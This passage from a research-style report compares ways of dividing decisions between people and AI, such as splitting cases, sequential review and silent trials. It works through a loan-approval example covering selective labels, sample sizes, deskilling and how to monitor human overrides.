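In response, Vaccaro and colleagues recommended measures that account for how serious different errors are. They also argued that comparing combinations with people alone is appropriate when the stakes are high. The recommendation about measures is sound, but it can't supply information that the original experiments never collected. The comparison with people alone doesn't resolve the objection, since it still uses average performance. The typical study in the meta-analysis gave each participant about 30 cases, so an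 error that occurs once in 1,000 cases would come up for only about one participant in 33.

Average accuracy can also mislead when errors are common. Requiring both the loan officer and the AI to approve each loan saves the lender money, but it would count as worse performance in a meta-analysis of accuracy.

Another reviewer objected to calling any gain over people alone "weak synergy", because Google and Word would also qualify. Vaccaro and colleagues renamed it "human augmentation".

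People in these experiments also had little opportunity to learn when to trust the AI. Berger and colleagues re-analysed the same 74 papers, in a version dated May 2026, and found that the typical study lasted one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten papers included feedback. The average effect of combining people and AI, relative to the better of the two alone, was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but neither figure was clearly different from zero.

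The difference was larger when the AI explained its advice. The average was 0.30 with explanations and feedback, and −0.31 with explanations alone. Feedback may help people learn which explanations to trust, but no study in the set varied only feedback, and only 24 results combined it with explanations. The re-analysis is a good reason to run that experiment, but it doesn't update the meta-analysis for newer AI, because it uses the same data. A lender would also find it hard to give its officers prompt feedback, because defaults come late.

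### Comparing structures on the same cases

To find out whether one structure is better than another, researchers have to compare them on the same cases. Fügener and colleagues did this with data from a 2019 experiment in which people sorted 100 images into ten categories. One group of 146 worked alone, and another of 160 saw recommendations from an AI that was right on 77 of the images.

The researchers then simulated a mixed design that assigned each image to the AI, to people with AI advice or to people alone. With enough human labour for an average of one judgment per image, the AI alone judged the 64 easiest images, and one person with AI advice judged each of the next 16. That left enough labour for about four people to judge each of the 20 hardest images without AI. The table shows the gain in accuracy over having one unaided person judge each image.

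| Situation | AI decides all | People with AI advice decide all | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 8.9 points | 11.7 points | 19.5 points |
| AI weaker than people | −8.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| AI stronger than people | 25.9 | 21.5 | 25.6 |
| People and AI find the same images hard | 9.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| People and AI find different images hard | 8.3 | 15.1 | 24.0 |

In the main analysis, the mix gained far more than either simpler design. Almost all of the gain came from replacing people with AI on suitable images (16.9 points) and moving those people to harder ones (3.0 points). Advice reduced the gain by 0.4 points. When the AI was stronger, or when people and the AI struggled with the same images, the mix did no better than the AI alone. These results support splitting the work by case, but only if people are better than the AI at some recognisable group of cases.

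The mix also assumes that moving people to harder images doesn't change how they work. Nobody in the experiment spent an hour judging only the hardest ones. The simulated comparisons between the hybrid confirmation tree and AI advice have the same weakness. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) compares ways of organising data-analysis teams, including shared memory and points where a person must approve the work, but it also simulates the people and calls for tests with real users. Trials with real people, such as the MASAI breast-screening trial and the Philippine hiring experiment, usually compare fewer structures.

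### Predicting the best design from one experiment

Testing every possible way of dividing the work would take too many experiments. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) proposes measuring once how people respond to AI predictions, then using the results to calculate how other ways of dividing the work would perform. The paper calls this measurement a sufficient statistic because, under its assumptions, the calculation requires no other information about human behaviour.

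The statistic is a function, *V*(*x*), that gives the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after learning that the AI gives it a probability *x* of being true. The AI's estimates must be calibrated; for example, about 70% of the statements it rates at 70% must be true. An AI deciding alone is then right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The designer lets the AI decide when that probability exceeds *V*(*x*), and otherwise passes the statement to a person.

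In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 factual statements after seeing the language model GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true. The participants could search the web, but the model could not. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. But when the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

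Agarwal and colleagues used these results to predict the accuracy of several designs, and then tested them on new participants in September.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide after seeing the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide after seeing one of three levels of probability | 73.2% | 72.5% |
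| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest after seeing its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Both splits did better than that, and better than every design in which people decided every case. Showing people the AI's estimate on the doubtful cases made no clear difference, which fits what Agarwal and colleagues concluded from the chest X-ray study.

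The method correctly predicted all the important differences between designs, and none of its predictions was off by more than 1.6 percentage points. But a joint test found differences between the predictions and the results that would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if the predictions were exact. A lender could use the method to narrow its options, but a predicted advantage of half a point is too small to rely on.

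Measuring people without AI would have been a worse guide to how they perform with it. For statements that the AI rated as probably false, the accuracy of unaided people suggested that people with AI would be right 61% of the time, but they were right 73% of the time. A lender that wants to predict how well officers will do with AI advice therefore has to observe them using it.

The central assumption in Agarwal and colleagues is that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, regardless of which cases it represents. This can fail if people and AI have the same information. Suppose people see "50%" for a mixture of true and false statements, all of which the AI can classify correctly. A person with the same information would also classify them all correctly, although *V*(50%) might be no better than guessing. In the experiment, the correlation between the judgments of unaided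 people and the AI was low, between 0.13 and 0.20 once the researchers controlled for whether the statement was true. The correlation could be much higher for an officer and an AI that read the same credit file.

The method also leaves out designs that combine the person's judgment with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the possible gain separately, by finding the best rule for combining people's answers with the AI's probabilities. That rule was right 75.3% of the time, barely more often than the better split. However, people had seen the AI's estimate before answering, so this didn't test combining independent judgments.

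### Whether the five features predict the best structure

All these experiments compared structures on one task or a few similar tasks. To test the 2019 framework, researchers would have to vary the task's features and the structure together, and check whether the structure the framework recommends for each kind of task performs best.

That would be a large experiment. If each of the five features is either high or low, there are 32 kinds of task, and testing the five structures on each would take 160 combinations. Eight carefully chosen kinds of task could be enough to estimate the separate effect of each feature, but would still need 40 combinations. Each kind should also include several example tasks, so that the result doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one. *The Task Space* (2026), which is about teams in general, notes that most studies use only one or a handful of tasks and that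 researchers lack a principled way to say how similar two tasks are. Its map of 102 tasks from published experiments could help in choosing the examples.

No experiment seems to have varied all five features and the structure together. Carpanese reviewed 27 works on fitting AI to the circumstances of a business decision, including five reports by consultants and other practitioners, and found that most recent contributions were conceptual. The review is a master's thesis with a narrow search that excluded studies of healthcare and psychology, where many of the relevant experiments took place. It is therefore better evidence about the management literature than about research as a whole.

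One of the 27 works did compare different kinds of decision. Carpanese describes a quasi-experiment by Hao, Demir and Eyers (2024), in which people discussed business scenarios with and without ChatGPT. Hao, Demir and Eyers concluded that AI should support people in familiar situations but dominate in unfamiliar ones, where people rely more on intuition. Carpanese recommends the opposite for unfamiliar strategic decisions, with people dominating and AI supporting them. The quasi-experiment can't settle the question because it only compared discussions with and without AI, and did not vary who made the final decision.

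Carpanese applies the frameworks to seven business scenarios, from acquisitions to email marketing. These scenarios can illustrate a recommendation but can't test it, because the same person wrote the scenario and chose the answer, and no outcome could prove that answer wrong. The One New Zealand examples describe real work but have a similar limitation.

Some research bears on individual features:

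| Feature | Closest evidence | Why it doesn't test the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Combinations gained more from creating than from deciding | The experiments on creating also differed in other ways, and nearly all used the same structure |
| Interpretability | Explanations made no clear difference to performance on average | The framework asks whether people can justify a decision, not whether explanations make it more accurate |
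| Alternative set | Models of shortlists show when cutting the options helps | The results depend on assumptions about how people and AI rank the options |
| Speed | AI interviews made hiring slower because recruiters took longer to review them | The experiment did not vary the deadline |
| Replicability | Language models can give different answers to the same question | These studies do not compare decision structures |

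Management research on decision structures and experiments on human-AI collaboration have also developed partly separately. *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans* cites Puranam's 2021 article but not the 2019 framework, although both concern the choice between replacing people and working with them.

The five features mostly leave out the best-supported predictors, which are how accurate each party is, whether the two make different mistakes, and how well the AI's confidence identifies the cases it will get wrong. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds a theoretical reason to consider how much of the AI's information the person already has. In its model, AI advice always helps if the two share little information, even when the person mistakenly treats all of the AI's information as new. If they share a moderate amount, a weak AI can make the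 person's decisions worse by leading them to count the same evidence twice, so it is better to withhold the advice.

These predictors describe a particular person and a particular AI at work on a task. Two banks could therefore benefit from different structures even if they offer identical loans and rate them identically on all five features. If one bank's officers know the local employers and the other's see only the credit file, the first bank may gain from combining its officers' judgments with the AI's, and the second from letting the AI decide.

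The five features may still help rule out structures, but choosing between two that both meet the deadline and can provide reasons requires measurement.

### Participants, tasks and stronger AI

Most tasks in this research have right answers that a researcher can look up. That makes accuracy easy to measure, but it excludes decisions such as whether to enter a new market, where the firm never learns what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Participants in the fact-checking and image experiments were members of the public recruited online, who had less training than loan officers or doctors and much less to lose from a mistake.

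Professionals may also have different weaknesses. Agarwal and colleagues found that their fact-checkers gave too much weight to their own information but roughly the right weight to the AI's. Correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the slight neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1. The radiologists in the chest X-ray study, by contrast, mainly erred by giving the AI too little weight. Training people to be less confident in their own judgment might therefore help the fact-checkers but do little for the radiologists.

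The AI in most of these experiments is also weaker than today's. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and gave it web access. They assumed that people would respond to a given probability as they had before.

| Accuracy on a sample of 5,000 statements | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
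| People decide after seeing the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best split, with people seeing the AI's probability | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that people decide in the best split | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, having people make the final decision was slightly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. With the newer model, it lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. The best split still gives people about one statement in seven, but this adds less than half a percentage point of accuracy, which may not justify paying them. The model may also be more accurate than the table shows. When the researchers checked 20 of its supposed errors, they found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

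Stronger AI would therefore change how the structures compare wherever people and AI work from the same information. The AI would outperform people on more tasks, and human reviewers would have more chances to reject correct advice. The harm from double counting might shrink, because in the Bayesian model a sufficiently capable AI makes up for it. People with AI advice would then do better than people without AI, but not necessarily better than AI alone.

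Other findings apply however good the AI is. The best structure would still depend on whether the person and the AI make the same mistakes, whether some errors are worse than others, and whether the person has information that the AI lacks.

It is harder to predict whether combinations will keep their advantage in creation tasks. If people mainly contribute ideas and AI mainly fills in the routine parts, the advantage could disappear once AI is better at producing ideas too. The experiments in the meta-analysis ended in June 2023, and Vaccaro and colleagues noted that the few studies of generative AI that measured performance tended not to test the AI working alone. Without that comparison, a study can show that AI helps a writer, but it can't show whether the two together do better than the AI alone.

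## Testing a structure before and after it is adopted

A lender has to test structures with its own officers and AI. The steps below start with the cheapest and safest test, and they produce the evidence that HAIF requires before an AI gains more autonomy.

1. Run the AI silently beside current practice, so that it judges every case but nobody acts on its answers.
2. Record people's judgments of the same cases before they see anything from the AI.
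3. Count each party's false approvals and false refusals separately, and count the cases on which both make the same mistake.
4. Put a price on each kind of mistake and on human work, and drop the structures that are clearly too expensive.
5. Assign live cases at random to the structures that remain.
6. Keep measuring after choosing one.

### Running the AI silently

Hospitals call the first step a silent trial. As Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) explains, the AI runs in the setting where it will be used, but the clinical team doesn't get its results at the time of treatment. In a lender's silent trial, the AI would score each application as it arrives while loan officers decide as usual.

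Testing on old files takes fewer resources, but testing on live ones also exposes practical faults. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* mentions data that don't arrive reliably, and delays or too many alerts, which would make a system unworkable. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) adds that a silent trial can help an organisation choose thresholds, such as the range of risk in which the lender's AI should pass a file to an officer.

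A silent trial is of little use if nobody checks the AI's answers. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covered 75 articles published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures of performance, but far fewer reported checking the AI's output against what clinicians on site had established. Regulatory authorisation doesn't guarantee that a device has been clinically evaluated either. According to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026), researchers had evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States.

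The silent run is also the best time to measure shared errors, because officers can't copy an answer they haven't seen. Of the loan AI's 40 false approvals, an officer whose errors are independent of the AI's would repeat about 10, and one who tends to make the same errors might repeat 24. The first number would rarely exceed 15 by chance, and the second would rarely fall below 18, so 1,000 applications with known outcomes are enough to tell the two officers apart.

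A silent run, in which people don't see the AI's answers, can't show how they will behave once they do. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent run also can't directly establish whether a system saves pathologists work.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A thousand known outcomes are hard to collect. The officers still decide during the silent run, so the lender finds out who repays only among the applicants they approve. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it also affects bail, school admissions and hiring. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair a credit model is for all applicants.

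In the loan example, the officer approves 730 applicants, of whom 680 repay and 50 don't. Judged on these loans alone, the officer was right 93% of the time. The AI would have approved 612 of the good loans and refused 40 of the bad ones, so it appears to be right 89% of the time. The true figures for all 1,000 applications are 83% for the officer and 88% for the AI. The officer looks better only because the approved loans exclude the 120 applicants the officer wrongly refused. When measured by cost, the approved loans instead overstate the AI's advantage, putting it at 132 units when it is really 90.

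*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes missing outcomes that exist but are hidden from those that never occur. A patient whose scan a radiologist cleared either has a tumour or doesn't, and a later scan may reveal it. An applicant who is refused a loan, however, never gets the chance to repay it.

The most direct remedy is to approve a few refused applicants at random. Of the 270 applications the officer refused, 150 are unsound, so approving 30 at random would produce about 17 bad loans and 13 good ones, at a net cost of 70 units. Smaller loans would reduce this cost, although somebody who repays $500 might not repay $5,000. A court has less freedom to release people at random when a judge considers them dangerous.

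The lender could instead compare strict and lenient officers, as Kleinberg and colleagues did with judges. That requires files to reach officers more or less at random, and the lender would still learn nothing about applicants whom even the most lenient officer refuses.

The lender could also have a model predict the missing outcomes, but a model that has learned only from approved applicants may be wrong about the others. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives conditions for an exact estimate. Among applicants with the same recorded data, approval must be unrelated to whether they would repay, and applicants of every kind must have some chance of approval. An officer who refuses people because of a rumour that their employer is closing breaks the first condition. Without such assumptions, the lender can only calculate a range. The AI made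 78 mistakes on the visible loans and could be right or wrong about all 270 others, so its accuracy is between 65% and 92%.

Experts can also estimate what would have happened under a different decision. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such estimates for neurological patients, because treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery doctors can observe. It evaluates the model separately on cases with known outcomes and cases with expert estimates. The lender should separate them too, because senior officers who estimate which refused applicants would have repaid may misjudge them in the same ways as the officers who refused the loans.

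### The loan structures at full price

Once the lender has estimated the mistakes, it can add the cost of labour. The table assumes that each time an officer reads a file, it costs 0.1 units, or $50 if a unit is worth $500. The last column uses the less favourable assumptions from earlier sections, that officers approve 60% of the unsound applications that the AI approves or, in the split, do worse on doubtful files.

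| Structure | Readings by officers | Cost of mistakes | Total with readings | Total if officers do worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 1,000 | 370 | 470 | 470 |
| AI alone | 0 | 280 | 280 | 280 |
| AI-first sequence | 760 | 238 | 314 | 384 |
| Officer first, or both must approve | 1,000 | 238 | 338 | 408 |
| Split by case | 300 | 215 | 245 | 340 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 1,246 | 176 | about 301 | about 350 |

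The tree's mistakes cost the least in total, but once the lender pays for readings, the tree ranks third, behind the split and the AI alone. It needs more than four times as many readings as the split, and the extra readings cost more than the mistakes they prevent. The split is cheapest overall when a reading costs between about $21 and $108. The tree is cheapest below that range, and the AI alone is cheapest above it. The AI-first sequence is never cheapest, because the split needs fewer readings and its mistakes cost less.

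The AI alone performs best in the last column because it is the only structure in the table that doesn't depend on the officers. So the choice between the split and full delegation depends on how officers perform on doubtful files. The table leaves out the cost of the AI itself, which would have to exceed 190 units per 1,000 applications for the officer alone to be cheaper than the AI alone.

### Assigning live cases at random

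The remaining structures need a trial on real decisions, sensibly starting with a few officers. For AI that helps doctors choose heart drugs, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* puts an early study of how clinicians use the system after the silent run and before the randomised trial.

Small differences take many cases to detect. If two structures are right with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and every outcome is known, the number of cases each needs is

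*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Telling 88% accuracy from 90% therefore takes about 3,800 cases per structure. If both structures can judge the same cases, as in a silent run, and they disagree on 10% of them, about 2,000 cases in total are enough.

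Randomising also goes a long way towards solving the selective labels problem. Two large random groups contain about the same number of unsound applicants, even if nobody knows what that number is. It follows that

difference in false refusals = difference in refusals + difference in false approvals.

Suppose officers decide 1,000 applications and refuse 270, and 50 of the applicants they approve default. The AI decides another 1,000 and refuses 240, and 40 of the applicants it approves default. The AI has made 30 fewer refusals and 10 fewer false approvals, so it must have made 40 fewer false refusals. The lender can work this out without knowing whether any refused applicant would have defaulted.

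Imai and colleagues used the same principle in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. In randomly chosen hearings, they showed the judge a risk-assessment formula's recommendation on whether to require cash bail. In interim data from 1,891 hearings, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation 30% of the time when the judge hadn't seen it and 24% of the time when the judge had. Seeing it didn't make the decisions more accurate. The formula never decided a case by itself, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done alone. Even so, it was clearly worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, largely because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

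Angelova and colleagues found the opposite for most bail judges in another American city. A third court couldn't safely rely on either result.

However, missing outcomes and rare, expensive mistakes add noise. To detect a difference from the AI alone in the cost of mistakes, the lender would need about 1,800 applications per structure for the tree, 5,000 for the split and 8,900 for the AI-first sequence. It would need about 17,000 to show that the split also saves enough to pay for its readings. A lender with 5,000 applications a year can't run that trial. It would do better to use the silent run to rule out the worst structures, then choose one it could afford even if its officers were weaker than expected.

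### Loss of skill

Random assignment can mislead if the same people work in both groups, because using AI on some cases may change how they handle the rest. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found signs of this at four Polish centres where doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. From late 2021, an AI system marked suspected growths on the screen on some days and was switched off on others.

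The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before its introduction and 22.4% of 648 after. On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%. A trial that compared only days with and without AI after its introduction would have shown a gain of about three percentage points, although the doctors had done better before AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that published trials of such systems have exaggerated the benefit in this way.

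The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the workload might explain the fall, and doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination also hardly changed. However, the later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate. In a reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues called their work hypothesis-generating, which seems right.

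In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and found no loss of skill. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before they had AI and 30.0% after they gave it up. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI entirely. But some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did few examinations in the last phase, and the measure excluded smaller growths.

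The case for a lasting loss of skill is therefore weak. A temporary loss would still matter to an organisation whose AI sometimes fails, because during an outage people have to work without the help they are used to.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published letter about the Polish study, prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". People practise less of what the tool does reliably and turn their attention to other parts of the job. This becomes dangerous only if the organisation fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular work with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. A lender that did this would need about 980 AI-free files from each period to detect a fall in accuracy from 83% to 78%. It should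 therefore pool its officers' results, because 50 files from one officer would show very little.

### Effort when the AI has authority

An officer whose skills have not declined may still use them less. The economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans modelled an organisation that gives either a person or an AI the authority to decide. The person must work to find out which option is best, and has less reason to do so if the AI will decide.

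Suppose that phoning an applicant's employer takes effort that the officer values at $10, and has a 20% chance of turning a wrong decision into a right one, which earns the officer $100. If the officer has the authority to decide, the call is worth $20. If the AI decides and takes account of the officer's findings only one time in three, the call is worth less than $7, so the officer won't make it. The officer's effort falls here even if the AI is no more accurate than before, whereas under incentive collapse it falls because the AI makes fewer mistakes.

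In the model, an organisation that needs the person's effort is more likely to leave authority with the person, and may even invest less in making the AI reliable. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) describes the danger of people falling asleep at the wheel, and quotes Athey as saying that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their job. The lender could, for example, pay officers for useful information even when the AI makes the final decision. The lender should also be wary of error rates from the silent run, because it measured them while the officers still had authority.

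### What each party can learn

Officers and AI systems both change with experience, and the structure affects what experience they get. Puranam describes this learning by whether each party gets feedback on its own decisions or only on the joint result, and by whether it can see the other party's information, reasoning and results.

Feedback on joint decisions can hide a decline in one party's judgment. Suppose an officer and an AI must both approve a loan, and the officer starts approving 35% of unsound applications instead of 25%. The officer now makes 20 more false approvals per 1,000 applications, but the AI stops 16 of them. The results show only four more bad loans, so the officer has little reason to notice the decline.

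Whoever decides first limits what the other can learn, even when the two get separate feedback and don't communicate. Puranam gives the example of two bank officers who handle mortgage applications one after the other. In the lender's AI-first sequence, the officer sees 40 unsound applications per 1,000 instead of 200, and only ten of those become loans that default. A new officer would take years to learn what a bad application looks like.

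The AI has the same problem if the lender retrains it on repayment records, because those cover only the loans that both parties approved. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies this loop, in which a model's decisions determine which outcomes are available to train its next version, and calls it naive to use the accepted cases alone. If the AI wrongly refuses everyone in one occupation, the records will contain no repaid loans from that occupation to reveal the error. Approving some applicants at random would give both the AI and the officer some of the missing examples.

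When people judge every case independently, the structure filters less of what they experience. Berger and colleagues suggest that the hybrid confirmation tree may protect human judgment for this reason, though their simulations couldn't test that.

### Signs that a structure is failing

In *Human review*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, advises organisations to log each override of an AI decision with the reason for it, and to report test results to senior management. Organisations have few other examples to follow. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI in use, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in practice. The responses in the table are therefore based mostly on reasoning about how each structure works.

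| Sign | What it may mean | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides are near zero | The AI is nearly always right, or people have stopped checking | Plant files with known errors. If people miss them, reduce their caseload, have them judge before seeing the AI's answer, or drop the review |
| Overrides lower accuracy or raise costs | People object to things that don't affect the outcome, or can't tell good advice from bad | Limit overrides to information the AI lacked, or to people with a good record |
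| People and AI disagree less than in the silent run | One of them has improved, or people now share the AI's mistakes | Have people judge a random sample without AI, and count the shared errors again |
| The AI passes on many more or fewer cases | The applicants have changed, or the AI's probabilities are no longer accurate | Compare the probabilities with recent outcomes and reset the range |
| People do worse on AI-free cases | They have lost practice or make less effort | Schedule more AI-free work if the organisation still needs the skill |
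| Random checks find more mistakes in unreviewed decisions | The AI has become less accurate | Bring back human review until somebody finds the cause |

A careful officer in the AI-first sequence refuses 18% of the files the AI has approved. If that rate fell to 1%, the lender could test the officer by planting 20 unsound files, each marked as approved by the AI. A careful officer should catch about 15, and catching fewer than ten would be hard to explain by chance. If nothing restores the officer's attention, dropping the review saves 76 units per 1,000 applications and loses almost nothing, because the officer was hardly changing any decisions.

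The lender would then have to treat its decisions as fully automated, but it may have to do so anyway. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, because the law may class their decisions as solely automated. An overall override rate can hide this. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes hiring managers who weigh up the successful candidates properly but may reject others with a click because of a low score. An organisation should therefore calculate separate override rates for the AI's approvals and its refusals.

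Harmful overrides are harder to detect, because an officer who overrules an approval prevents the loan that would have shown who was right. The lender could make a random tenth of these blocked loans anyway. With a careful officer, that would mean about 14 loans per 1,000 applications, at a net cost of roughly 4 units. If more than five borrowers repay for each one who defaults, the overrides cost more than they save. The lender would need well over 100 of these loans for a reliable answer, so a small lender might wait years.

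The right response depends on why the overrides fail. Officers who can tell good advice from bad but are too reluctant to accept it may improve if the lender shows them how often their past overrides were wrong. If officers can't tell the difference, persuading them to accept more advice only brings their decisions closer to the AI's, and the lender still pays for every reading.
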